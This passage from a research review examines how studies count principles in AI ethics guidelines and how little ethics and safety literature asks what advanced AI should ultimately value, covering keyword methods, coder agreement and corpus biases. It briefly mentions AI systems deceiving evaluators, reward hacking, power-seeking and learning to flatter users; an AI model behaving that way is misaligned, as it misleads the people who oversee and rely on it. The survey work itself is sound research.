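All these shares count each document once, regardless of its author or length. *AI Through Ethical Lenses*, a review of eight guidelines on AI in healthcare, includes one of two pages and another of 114 pages from the World Health Organization (WHO). A principle named only in the two-page guideline would have the same share, one in eight, as a principle named only in the WHO's. The table in Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) gives IBM's short list of keywords its own column, like any other guideline.

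Giving every document equal weight can still favour long reports, which have more room to mention each principle at least once and so tend to add to more of the totals. A study that records only whether a principle appears counts a passing remark on page 80 of a report the same as a company's main commitment.

Organisations that published several documents have more weight in the count. The 84 documents include three yearly reports by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, and two versions of the same text by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. IBM, Intel and Microsoft each appear twice, while the joint statement by the leaders of the G7 countries appears once. Schiff and colleagues avoided part of this problem by keeping only the latest version of each document.

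Some regions contribute few documents to these counts. About two thirds of the 200 documents that Corrêa and colleagues collected come from Western Europe and North America, and only one comes from Africa. The Council of Europe (2020) likewise reported that such documents come mainly from Europe, North America and Asia. The searches explain part of the imbalance, since none of these teams could read every language. Corrêa and colleagues point out that 17 African Union states have privacy and data protection laws, which a search for AI guidelines would miss.

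Weighting makes little difference to some figures, such as the average number of topics per document in Schiff and colleagues' corpus. That average is 15.2, and it would be 14.7 if the three sectors had equal weight or about 15.8 if they were weighted by their pages. Weighting by pages reduces the influence of companies, which wrote 23% of the documents but, going by average lengths, only about 9% of the pages.

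A ranking can change a lot depending on whether it counts documents or the states that support them. Suppose eight companies each publish a page that names trust but not solidarity, and two intergovernmental texts, each supported by 40 states, name solidarity but not trust. Trust leads by 80% to 20% when documents are counted, but solidarity has all the support when states are counted.

The right way to weight documents depends on the purpose. Counting documents suits a study of what organisations choose to publish. A study of which principles affect how people build AI would have to weight each text by its influence, which is much harder to measure than its length. Corrêa and colleagues object to selecting documents by popularity, because a description of world opinion should include as many viewpoints as possible.

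### How recent are the documents?

The guidelines counted are older than the studies' publication dates suggest, and none of the counts describes the guidelines of 2024 to 2026. Corrêa and colleagues published their study in 2023, but 129 of their 200 documents (64.5%) date from 2017 to 2019, including 61 from 2018. Gornet and colleagues presented their study in June 2024 but included only documents that an earlier study or repository had listed.

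The order of principles has changed quickly before. Fairness, reliability and dignity led in 2014, when transparency was not among the ten most common principles. Accountability led in 2017 and transparency in 2018. The rankings for the early years are unreliable because there are few documents from those years. Many documents date from 2018, so that year's priorities strongly influence the overall result.

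Truthfulness seems likely to appear more often in later guidelines. It appears in only 8.5% of the documents from 2014 to 2022, but organisations wrote nearly all of these before millions of people began asking chatbots for information. Corrêa and colleagues considered many of the guidelines outdated on this point by 2023.

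## How often do ethics papers and guidelines ask what advanced AI should ultimately value?

A short search found no study that counts how many ethics papers or guidelines address the question of what advanced AI should ultimately value. Several studies count related topics, such as mentions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) or moral concern for animals, and their results suggest that few guidelines address the question. Papers on the ethics of generative AI do address it, but their number is unknown.

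### The nearest thing to a direct count

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and 91% did not refer to a specific group of people whose values an AI should follow.

These are alignment papers, not ethics papers, but their labels illustrate two problems a direct count would face. A paper can name a group without arguing that an AI should follow it. For example, one of the 94, a 2022 paper on training GPT-3 to follow instructions, acknowledges that the procedure mostly gives the model the preferences of the paid labellers and the researchers. Conversely, the hypothetical paper arguing that a superhuman AI should promote the welfare of every creature able to suffer names no group of humans, so it would fall among the 91% even though it plainly meets the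 test for the ultimate-value question.

Another of the 94 papers deals with superhuman models and mentions human values but sets them aside. It assumes that researchers can make such a model safe enough to avoid catastrophe before anyone has settled what human values are. A keyword search would count this paper even though it doesn't address what advanced AI should ultimately value.

Two of the team's members read each paper, and their agreement was low:

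| Question about each paper | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Does it define value? | 75% | 0.22 |
| Does it state which humans' values? | 80% | 0.30 |
| Does it hold that AI should follow human values? | 57% | 0.09 |

Lopsided answers can lower kappa, so the team also reports a measure that assumes chance agreement of one half. This measure is 0.50 and 0.60 for the first two rows but only 0.14 for the last, so lopsided answers don't explain the disagreement there. The last row is the closest to the ultimate-value question because it records a paper's position on what AI ought to do. A direct count would probably run into similar disagreement unless the codebook included many worked examples.

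### AGI in 27 sets of principles

In *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) searched 27 sets of AI principles for ten topics, including fairness, privacy, safety and "AGI/ASI" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Thirteen of the sets came from academia, non-profits and other non-governmental bodies, four from governments and ten from industry.

Each topic began with keywords that the team chose by hand. For AGI/ASI, these were "AGI", "superintelligence" and "super intelligence". The team then extended the lists with word vectors, which are strings of numbers that a program assigns to words according to the words that usually surround them. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

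similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this invented example uses two. If "fairness" is (3, 1) and "unfair" is (2, 1), their similarity is 7 / (√10 × √5) ≈ 0.99. If "river" is (−1, 3), its similarity to "fairness" is 0. For each keyword, the team ranked other words by similarity and kept them in order until they reached one with an obviously different meaning. For "fairness", this added "fair", "fairer", "unfair" and "unfairness".

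This probably worked less well for AGI, because the vectors came from news articles, where "AGI" can also mean adjusted gross income, a figure on American tax returns. If a tax word ranked near the top, the rule would have ended the list almost immediately.

A set of principles counted as covering a topic if it contained even one word from the list. One of the 27 sets covered all ten topics, so at least one mentions AGI or superintelligence. According to the team, most of the 27 do not, so at most 13 do, which puts the share between 4% and 48%.

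Even the exact figure would measure something else. It would be too high for the ultimate-value question because one mention is enough, even a dismissive one. It would also be too low, because a text can take a position on what advanced AI should value without using any of the keywords. Zeng and colleagues quote several such statements themselves:

| Statement | Organisation | Bearing on the ultimate-value question |
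|---|---|---|
| AI should promote the well-being of all sentient creatures | Montréal Declaration | Includes animals among those whose interests count |
| For the foreseeable future, AI should not have rights equal to human rights and should always be subordinate to human judgement | Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) | Gives human judgement the final say |
| AI must follow the same ethical guidelines as the society's members if it is to become a member or "quasi-member" of society | Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence | Treats a future AI as something with duties of its own |
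| AI systems will not realistically become conscious or independent agents | IBM | Removes one reason for giving weight to an AI's own interests |

None of these sentences contains an AGI keyword. The Montréal sentence would count towards the "humanity" topic because "well-being" is one of that topic's keywords, even though the sentence's point is that humans aren't the only ones who matter.

At least one of the 27 texts explicitly says what advanced AI should ultimately value. The last of the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2017, says that superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals and benefit all of humanity. It states this in one sentence, without an argument. Guidelines usually state their values without defending them, so the test of whether a paper *argues* about ultimate values needs to be loosened before anyone applies it to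 guidelines.

Zeng and colleagues recommend long-term planning for AGI, and principles that consider humans and future AI together instead of humans alone. They also suggest reading different sets of principles as complements, since a text that omits a topic may have another emphasis. This caution applies to their own figures too. For example, SAP's principles don't cover AGI, but SAP sells business software and had little reason to write about it.

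### What Hagendorff found missing

Thilo Hagendorff, a philosopher of technology, compared 21 guidelines on 22 issues in the 2019 preprint of *The Ethics of AI Ethics*. The version published in 2020 covers 22 guidelines. His rule was stricter than that of Zeng's team: he marked an issue only if a guideline discussed it in at least a paragraph. He made an exception for guidelines so short that they consist entirely of brief mentions.

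Privacy, accountability and fairness each appear in 17 of the 21 guidelines. Two of the other issues come near the ultimate-value question:

- **Common good, sustainability and well-being** appear in 15 guidelines (71%). Hagendorff marked OpenAI's charter here, which is about AGI, but also IBM's short list for designers of everyday products. The label would therefore count far too much.
- **Cultural differences in ethically aligned design** appear in two. This is the closest label to the question of whose values an AI should follow. But both entries are versions of one IEEE document, so a single organisation accounts for the whole count.

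According to Hagendorff's preprint, no guideline discusses machine consciousness, the danger of a malevolent AGI, or existential threats. Hagendorff suggests this is because most guideline writers came from computer science, where he says experts tended to regard strong AI as absurd, rather than from philosophy or other speculative disciplines.

The claim about existential threats is too strong. The Asilomar principles, which are among his 21 guidelines, call for caution about AI systems that improve themselves and for planning against existential risks. The principles are only 646 words long, so these brief passages should have counted under his exception for short texts. "Hardly any guideline" would be safer and would agree with Schiff and colleagues, who found that AGI and existential threats were among the least covered topics in 112 documents, but not absent.

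Danger and final values are different subjects. A guideline could cover control of a powerful AI in detail without specifying what the AI is for. The passage in the preprint most relevant to ultimate values is Hagendorff's observation that only the Montréal Declaration explicitly forbids AI systems from imposing a lifestyle or an idea of "good living" on people. This is a position on what AI should value, since it rules out an AI that makes people live well by the AI's own standards. His table has no row for it, so anyone who used only the table would miss it.

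Hagendorff also observes that the most frequent principles are those that have, or could have, technical fixes. For example, software can measure a gap in error rates between two groups or hide personal data. If guidelines include principles for this reason, they are likely to leave out the question of what AI should ultimately value, because no tool can settle whether an AI should give people what they want or what is good for them.

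### Whose interests count

An instruction to promote welfare is incomplete unless it specifies whose welfare counts. Suppose two AIs both aim to promote welfare, and each must decide whether to use cages to supply a city with eggs. Cages would lower prices and raise people's welfare by 100 units, but reduce the hens' welfare by 300 units. An AI that considers only people would choose the cages, while one that gives hens equal weight would reject them.

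The question of what AI should ultimately value therefore includes whose interests count, which is not quite the same as whose *values* the AI should follow. People could decide that an AI should care about hens for their own sake, and not only as a source of eggs, even though hens have no views on AI policy. Philosophers describe this as giving hens intrinsic value, which *Nonhuman Value* (Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh, 2022) defines as being valuable for one's own sake. The paper rejects the view that only humans have intrinsic value, and surveys theories that extend it to other natural and artificial entities.

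Owe and Baum (2021), in *Moral Consideration of Nonhumans in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, counted how often AI ethics considers anything other than humans. Owe's summary of the work, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2021) published, gives these figures:

| What they examined | Total | No attention to nonhumans | Some attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of AI ethics principles | 84 | 76 (90%) | 8 (10%) |
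| AGI research and development projects | 45 | 40 (89%) | 5 (11%) |
| Chapters of the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* | 44 | 38 (86%) | 6 (14%) |

Jobin and colleagues, who had collected the 84 sets of principles, found sustainability in 14 of them. Only eight of the 84 consider nonhumans at all, so at least six must discuss sustainability without giving nonhumans moral consideration. Presumably they call for protecting the environment because people depend on it. A search for "environment" or "sustainability" would therefore overstate how many guidelines give nonhumans moral consideration.

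The row for AGI projects is the most relevant because these projects aim to build highly capable AI. Owe and Baum drew on earlier surveys of the projects, mainly on what the surveys recorded about their goals, so the row shows what projects declared. A project can state a generous goal and do nothing about it, and the developers of another may care about animals without mentioning them.

The whole table would miss some texts that ask what advanced AI should ultimately value and include others that don't. It leaves out texts that ask what a future AI should value but consider only humans, such as the Asilomar principle on superintelligence. It also doesn't require the AI to be highly capable, so a guideline on present software could count as giving attention to nonhumans if it asked developers to avoid harming wildlife.

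"Nonhumans" also includes AI systems. Owe and Baum name research on the moral status of AI, or whether an AI could have interests that matter, as the main exception to the general neglect of nonhumans. Their totals count work on AI and work on animals together, so a handbook with six chapters on robot rights and none on animals would have the same 14%.

### Final values in the ethics of generative AI

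The guidelines in these counts date from before ChatGPT. For newer work, the best source is Hagendorff (2024), in *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI*, a review of research papers from 2021 to January 2024. He built his corpus as follows:

1. He ran 29 keyword searches on Google Scholar, PhilPapers (a philosophy database) and a preprint server, and gave five prompts to an AI search tool. He took only the first 25 or 50 results of each, which came to 1,674.
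2. After removing duplicates he had 1,120 documents, and screening their titles and abstracts left 162.
3. He followed up references and watched for new publications, which added 17 overviews and reviews. The final corpus was 179 documents.

He then labelled the texts paragraph by paragraph, creating a new code whenever he found a new argument, principle or risk. He coded only normative statements, meaning those about harms, benefits, values or what people ought to do. This produced 378 codes, or "normative issues", which he grouped into 19 topics. Fairness ranked first by a wide margin, safety second and alignment ninth, just ahead of cybercrime.

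In 2019 Hagendorff found no guideline that discussed the danger of AGI. In the papers he examined five years later, safety was the second most discussed topic, and the possible arrival of human-level or superhuman models was a primary concern within it. These results show that an old count of guidelines is a poor guide to recent research, though they don't measure a trend, because one comes from guidelines and the other from papers.

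The review also found discussion of the ultimate-value question, or something very near it. Under alignment, Hagendorff describes the selection of appropriate values as a central debate and reports that it remains unclear who has the standing to give an AI its guidance. These points match the two halves of the test. He files a closely related worry, that AI systems impose their makers' values on other cultures, under fairness, so a count of the alignment topic would miss it. Most of the alignment topic concerns other problems, such as an AI that deceives its evaluators or collects its reward without doing the task.

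Hagendorff's ranking can't be turned into a share of papers either because, as Hagendorff explains in the published version, it counts mentions, and one article can contribute many. If one survey mentions reward hacking 30 times and 30 papers each mention copyright once, the two topics rank equally. Counting mentions probably favours alignment and safety, since the corpus includes long surveys of those fields, one of them 95 pages.

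The searches also favoured papers on alignment and safety. Five of the 29 keyword combinations were about these subjects, as were two of the five prompts. The other 24 combinations paired "ethics" or "risk" with a term for generative AI. None of the searches were for papers on fairness or privacy, yet fairness ranked first and alignment ninth.

Hagendorff left out papers that make purely philosophical arguments without referring to generative AI, papers about moral reasoning in AI systems, and books. These rules would have excluded the hypothetical paper on a superhuman AI and the welfare of all sentient creatures unless it mentioned something like a language model. They would also have excluded much of the philosophical literature on what a future AI should value. So although the review probably overcounts work on alignment in general, it could easily undercount work on the ultimate-value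 question.

Hagendorff calls the literature "solely anthropocentric" because it neglects the effects of generative AI on animals. This agrees with Owe and Baum's figures, but it is his judgment rather than a count, and he has argued in several earlier articles that AI ethics should take animals seriously. His selection rules may also have excluded relevant papers. The works he cites on animals date from 2021 to 2023 and, judging by their titles, deal with AI in general, so most would probably have failed the requirement to discuss generative AI.

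### Looking for examples at FAccT and AIES

A single accepted paper on what advanced AI should ultimately value would prove that FAccT or AIES publishes such work, but Hagendorff's references don't help much in finding one. His list includes five works labeled as FAccT or AIES papers: two classifications of harms and risks, a list of the risks of image generators, a review of research on audio generators, and a critique of ever-larger language models. Judging by their titles, none is about final values. When he discusses the choice of values and who may make it, he cites a survey of alignment, a working paper called "Aligned with Whom?" and an article in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. Authors who take up this question may well prefer such outlets. Laufer and colleagues suspected the same of philosophers in general.

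A coder would hesitate over two papers. In one, Smart and colleagues go beyond counting to argue that alignment researchers have reduced human values to individual preferences, which a program can then maximise. They say this leaves out values that belong to communities, change over time and conflict with each other. They also object to letting a small group of AI researchers choose values for everyone. A lenient coder would include the paper because it addresses which values AI should serve and whose, but a strict coder would exclude it because its main target is the training of language models that companies already sell. The paper carries a 2026 AAAI copyright notice, but this alone doesn't show that it is an AIES paper, because the AAAI also runs other conferences.

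*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) covers both present and future AI systems, so it comes closer to meeting the requirement that the AI be highly capable. It argues that researchers should stop trying to measure how "ethical" a system is and talk about its values instead. Because values always belong to someone, researchers would then have to state which values they mean and whose they are. This is an argument for asking the ultimate-value question, but it meets the test only if arguing "about" values includes arguing that people must specify them. I would include it, but the codebook should have a rule for such cases before anyone starts to count.

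A longer list of clear examples from FAccT and AIES would still not show what share of papers address what advanced AI should ultimately value, because someone looking for examples stops after finding a few and doesn't learn how many other papers qualify. AIES has accepted more than 800 papers, and ten examples could be all of the ones that qualify or a small part of them.

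## Do AI alignment and safety papers ask that question instead?

Mostly they do not, as far as the published counts can show. Alignment and safety papers from 2019 to 2026 deal mainly with how to train, test, understand and protect AI systems. A short search found no count with a separate category for papers about which values a highly capable AI should have. Some of these papers are probably counted under broader categories such as "alignment", and others are in journals, books and online forums that most counts leave out.

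### Three kinds of work on values

Alignment papers deal with values in at least three ways. Some teach a model to follow preferences people have expressed, some combine the preferences of people who disagree, and some argue about which values should guide AI. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), a review of alignment research, cites an example of each.

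Rafailov and colleagues (2023) work on learning preferences. Their method, direct preference optimization, uses data from people who have compared pairs of chatbot answers. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score, r, and that people are more likely to choose the answer with the higher score:

chance that people prefer A to B = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, people should choose A about 73% of the time. Earlier methods trained a separate model to estimate the scores, then trained the chatbot to give answers that score highly. Rafailov and colleagues train the chatbot directly, making the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The calculation is the same whatever people chose, so if they preferred flattery to honest advice, the chatbot would learn to flatter them.

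*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) deals with disagreement. This line of work draws on social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Suppose 60 people rate a blunt chatbot one point higher than a gentle one, while 40 people rate the gentle one three points higher. A majority vote selects the blunt chatbot by 60 to 40, but adding up the points selects the gentle one by 120 to 60. A paper on which rule is fairer touches on whose values count, but it still starts from the preferences people happen to have.

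In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) argues about what AI's goal should be, comparing AI that follows people's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values. These can conflict. A smoker may want an AI to order cigarettes even though a refusal would be in the smoker's interest. Interests aren't a safe guide either, since a theft can be in the thief's interest. Shen and colleagues follow Gabriel in treating values as the best available goal, but note that it is still difficult to decide which values to choose and who should choose them.

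Of the three papers, only Gabriel's comes close to meeting the test for the ultimate-value question. A strict coder might still object that the paper concerns AI in general, not only highly capable AI.

The label "value alignment" fairly describes all three papers, so it is a poor basis for a count. A corpus with 90 papers like Rafailov's, nine like Sorensen's and one like Gabriel's would contain 100 papers on value alignment.

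### What 411 alignment papers are about

Shen and colleagues started with 34,213 papers from January 2019 to January 2024. Most came from nine conferences on machine learning, language processing and human-computer interaction, and the team added some from FAccT, AIES and elsewhere. A keyword search left 2,136 papers, and further screening left 411.

The team sorted these papers into two groups. "Aligning AI to humans" covers how people express their values and how developers build those values into AI. "Aligning humans to AI" covers how people understand, use and adapt to AI, including work on AI tutors and on when to trust a system's advice. Many papers in the second group are not about an AI's values, so the total of 411 overstates how much work is.

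In the first group, most papers on specifying values use explicit feedback, such as ratings and rankings. Few infer values from indirect signs, such as the options people discard. Automatic tests of whether a system follows certain values are also much more common than tests that involve people. These findings are about how researchers get values into AI and check the result.

The review addresses values more directly in a table of 69 examples, which the team based on a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and extended with values from the papers. The table marks 26 of the 69 (38%) as unexamined by any paper in the corpus, including loyalty, wisdom, meaning in life and protecting the environment. It also gives no example paper for pleasure, which some philosophers consider the only thing good in itself.

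The values researchers examined include honesty, helpfulness, fairness and privacy, but also accuracy, efficiency and convenience. Most of the research classed under "achievement" concerns a system's general capability, so a chatbot that answers more questions correctly can count as better aligned with human values.

The marks in the table aren't completely reliable. Health is one of the 26 unexamined values, yet the review's text cites a study on mental health. The two people who coded each paper agreed 78% of the time, but this figure is not corrected for chance. Two coders who each marked a topic in a random tenth of the papers would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so 78% is not reassuring for rare topics.

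Shen and colleagues don't report how many of the 411 papers ask which values are right. Their six selection questions ask:

- which values researchers have aligned AI with
- how they measure those values
- how they build them into AI
- how people understand and evaluate AI's alignment
- how people and AI can work together
- how researchers adapt AI to groups with different values.

The team could include a paper that argues for one value over another if the paper also answered one of these questions. But the team excluded studies without any interaction between people and AI, so it would probably have rejected the hypothetical paper arguing that a superhuman AI should promote the welfare of every creature that can suffer.

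The team itself proposes that AI should follow the diverse values of the people and groups it affects, instead of one true moral theory. This is an answer to the question of whose values count, but the team bases it on its reading of earlier arguments, and the 411 papers can't show whether it is correct.

### What safety papers are about

The most detailed recent count is *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A language model read the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers that the machine learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2026 (without NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place). It classified 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety papers and assigned each one to one of 17 topics:

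| Topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to cause errors) | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI whose work is hard to check) | 164 | 7% |
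| Agent foundations (formal theories of agents and their decisions) | 27 | 1% |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 1% |
| AI welfare | 2 | 0.1% |
| Eight other topics | 212 | 9% |

None of the 17 topics is about which values AI should have. "AI welfare" normally refers to the interests of AI systems themselves, so it probably doesn't cover the paper on a superhuman AI. The language model might have put that paper under agent foundations or alignment training, or classified it as "ethics and fairness", a separate class outside the 2,328 safety papers. According to the post, the boundary between the safety class and the ethics and fairness class is fuzzy.

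Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Nearly 90% of the safety papers fall under the six largest topics, which mostly concern methods, so this growth isn't evidence of a similar rise in work on ultimate values.

*Whose Safety?* reports that agent foundations, the most theoretical kind of safety work, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. But the 2020 figures are consistent with a total of only 34 papers, six of them on agent foundations, so a few more or fewer would have changed the share a lot. This work also usually studies how an agent reasons or pursues goals, not which goals it should have. Its decline is therefore weak evidence about the ultimate-value question.

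The two counts also differ on what safety researchers studied most in 2020. Interpretability and understanding accounted for 55.9% of that year's safety papers in *Whose Safety?*, while the forum post ranks adversarial robustness first from 2020 to 2022. Both used language models to classify titles and abstracts. The difference probably comes from their choice of conferences and definitions of safety, and it is a reason not to rely on either count for a small topic.

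For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh read the papers themselves. They searched two large indexes, Web of Science and Scopus, on 1 November 2023, and followed references from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of the 2,783 results and sorted them by the risk each paper addresses. Of the eight types of risk, noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data, were the most common, and "undesirable behavior", which includes the papers on superintelligence, was the least common.

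The search terms help explain this order. Papers from the indexes had to contain a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and engineers often use "robust" for a method that still works on noisy data. A search for "values" and "artificial intelligence" would have produced a different ranking.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers by method. One category is "purely philosophical" research, which they describe as often related to value alignment. But of the ten papers they cite as examples, only three are about value alignment. The others deal with the risks of AGI, the responsible use of AI and whether an AI could be a legal person, so the size of this category would overstate the work on ultimate values within the corpus. But the team also excluded papers whose stated motivation didn't include a clear need for safe AI algorithms, which might well have ruled out a philosophy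 paper about animals' interests.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked at who does the research. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with at least one author at one of five companies or six American universities. They used keywords and a language model to find 1,178 papers (12%) on safety and reliability, then used the model to assign each paper one of eight labels. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, two of those labels.

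Their alignment label covers AI that fits human "values, expectations, and intents", but also deception, power-seeking and reward hacking. A paper on which values to choose could equally be labeled "ethics and bias", which includes ethical decision-making, or policy. Since each paper gets only one label, it would then not count toward the alignment total. Companies have an obvious reason to want better ways to train chatbots, and papers on those could account for all the growth in alignment papers.

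### Safety as the absence of unintended behaviour

Broader definitions give much larger totals. In *AI safety*, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University counts 11,829 safety articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the world total. That implies about 56,000 articles worldwide, 24 times as many as the forum post found at three conferences. One reason is that ETO's definition overlaps with research on trustworthy AI, as ETO acknowledges in *Who cares about trust?* Even so, an ETO study described in Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* found that safety made up only 2% of AI research.

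A larger corpus doesn't help if its definition of AI safety leaves out the question. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, an earlier study from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, grouped papers by their citation links. It defines AI safety as research to identify, prevent and mitigate "unintended behavior in AI systems". By this definition, a paper on what developers *ought* to intend isn't safety research. For example, if a company built an AI to serve only its shareholders and the AI did so, there would be no unintended behaviour to study.

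### What the alignment papers align AI with

Some reviews record what each paper aims to align AI with, which is a better clue than its topic. For *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), annotators gave papers one or more labels for their alignment target. The corpus has 497 alignment papers, 206 purely technical and 291 "sociotechnical", meaning they also consider people and society. The annotators found no clear target in 69 papers and labelled 62 with "safety". The 69 papers are 14% of the corpus, or 24% of the sociotechnical papers if the labels apply only to those.

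A paper can have a clear target, such as safety or satisfying users' preferences, without asking what an AI should ultimately value.

This may be why the share of papers without a clear target is so much lower than the 79% that Smart and colleagues found neither defined nor described values. Their figure also depends on the papers they started from. They chose four "seed" papers, each with more than 1,000 citations, and three have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles. A corpus that grows from such papers will contain a lot of work on learning preferences. If they had started from Gabriel's article, they would probably have found more papers that discuss what values are.

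Work on learning preferences is common outside that corpus too. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) covers more than 100,000 papers from over 20 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. By 2025, more than 200 papers a year were on preference alignment. No comparable figure exists for papers on combining preferences or on choosing values, so the relative amounts of the three kinds of work are unknown.

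Even reviews devoted to value alignment don't require a paper to take a position on values. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) left out papers that used "value" only for measurements or the output of a function. It kept papers on moral and social values even if they didn't try to define or measure those values.

An older study suggests this usage was already established in 2022. In *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues analysed papers and forum posts together and found five clusters, including one they called "value alignment". *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) quotes their definition, which covers "understanding and extracting human preferences" and stopping AI systems from acting against them. This describes the kind of work that Rafailov and colleagues do. Gabriel's article would fit the cluster's name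 better than its definition.

### Philosophy journals, books, reports and forums

Gabriel's article also shows how a count can miss a relevant work. It appeared in *Minds and Machines*, a philosophy journal, so it isn't in the forum post's corpus of conference papers. Strauss and colleagues covered DeepMind, where Gabriel worked, but they searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model" and "transformer", and the article's title and abstract contain none of these. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search included journals, but the article might have failed their requirement about safe algorithms.

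The four largest topic counts leave out different parts of the literature:

| Count | What it collected | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Papers from nine main conferences, plus a selection from elsewhere | Workshops, and most journals and books |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Publications in two indexes, plus some influential preprints | Most preprints, and forum posts |
| Strauss and colleagues | Work on generative AI from 11 organisations, including research posts by Anthropic and OpenAI | Authors elsewhere, and system cards (companies' reports on their models) |
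| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Papers accepted at three conferences | Workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts |

Books are the easiest works for these counts to miss. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has a whole chapter on how to choose the values of a superintelligent AI. It is too old for the counts that start in 2019 or 2020, and a count of conference papers would exclude it whatever its date. Qiu and colleagues counted AI ethics articles, so their count could not include the book either, although Bostrom is one of the most-cited authors in their study. A book can therefore influence hundreds of papers without adding to the number of works counted on its subject.

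Reports and research posts by companies can be missing even from large databases. OpenAlex, an open index of research, had no papers from Anthropic when Strauss and colleagues used it, so they collected them from the company's website. Even then, a 2022 OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, with about 13,000 citations, appeared in their data only as an earlier version without a citation count. That paper is also one of Smart and colleagues' four seeds. If a count can miss such a well-known paper, it can also miss an institute's report on the values of future AI.

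Forums matter because some safety researchers publish there first, or only there. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh call LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum central to some communities and list leaving them out as a limitation of their review. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cites at least five posts from these two forums, along with company blogs, a newsletter and a 1962 RAND memorandum. A search of conference proceedings would find none of these. The example shows how much alignment research is missing from the proceedings, but it doesn't show that the missing research is about ultimate values, since most of these works seem to be about methods.

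Adding forum posts to the count could lower the share of works on ultimate values even while raising their number. Suppose that 10 of 2,000 conference papers, or 0.5%, address the ultimate-value question. Adding 1,000 philosophy articles and books, 40 of which address it, would raise the share to 1.7% (50 of 3,000). Adding 10,000 forum posts instead, 40 of which address it, would lower the share to 0.4% (50 of 12,000).

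Researchers who include forums also have to decide what counts as one work. A post may be one paragraph or as long as a book, and the same argument may appear as a post, a preprint and a journal article. Strauss and colleagues removed duplicate titles and left out blog posts that only repeated a paper, but authors often change a title between versions. A team comparing how much philosophers and alignment researchers write about ultimate values would need to apply the same rules for length and duplicates to both literatures.

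## How separate are ethics and safety researchers?

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety mostly write papers with people from their own field, but the gap is smaller than the best-known figures suggest. About half of the authors who published at least twice between 2020 and 2025 used keywords from both fields. Because the ultimate-value question touches both fields, a count that covers only one could miss much of the work on it.

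The main measurement of this separation comes from *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (December 2025), by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller. They collected papers from 12 conferences: four on AI and machine learning in general, five on language processing, and FAccT, AIES and SaTML (a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning).

### From 102,329 papers to two labels

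Roytburg and Miller worked in five steps:

1. They read surveys of both fields and chose 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "gender bias".
2. A program searched the 102,329 papers and kept the roughly 11,800 that matched at least one keyword.
3. A language model read the titles and abstracts of these papers and rejected any whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. This left 6,442.
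4. Each paper got a score, which was its number of safety matches divided by all its matches. A score of 1 made it "pure safety", 0 made it "pure ethics", and anything in between made it "mixed".
5. They combined the scores of each author's papers to label the author in the same way.

| Label | Papers | Authors with one paper | Authors with two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure safety | 2,874 (44.6%) | 8,401 (52%) | 1,233 (27%) |
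| Pure ethics | 2,959 (45.9%) | 6,261 (39%) | 1,003 (22%) |
| Mixed | 609 (9.5%) | 1,464 (9%) | 2,328 (51%) |
| All | 6,442 | 16,126 | 4,564 |

Only the 4,564 authors in the last column are in the co-authorship network, and 51% of them are mixed. If authors with two papers had picked them at random from the corpus, 59% would be mixed (1 − 0.446² − 0.459²), and the share would be higher for authors with more papers. Authors therefore specialise, but less than the idea of two separate communities implies. A single keyword from the other list is enough to make an author mixed, so the share who do serious work in both fields is below 51%.

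The FAccT and AIES conferences supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers, so more than half of the 2,959 pure ethics papers must come from elsewhere. Many of these are probably by language-processing researchers who study problems such as biased word associations or hate speech.

### Homophily and shortest paths

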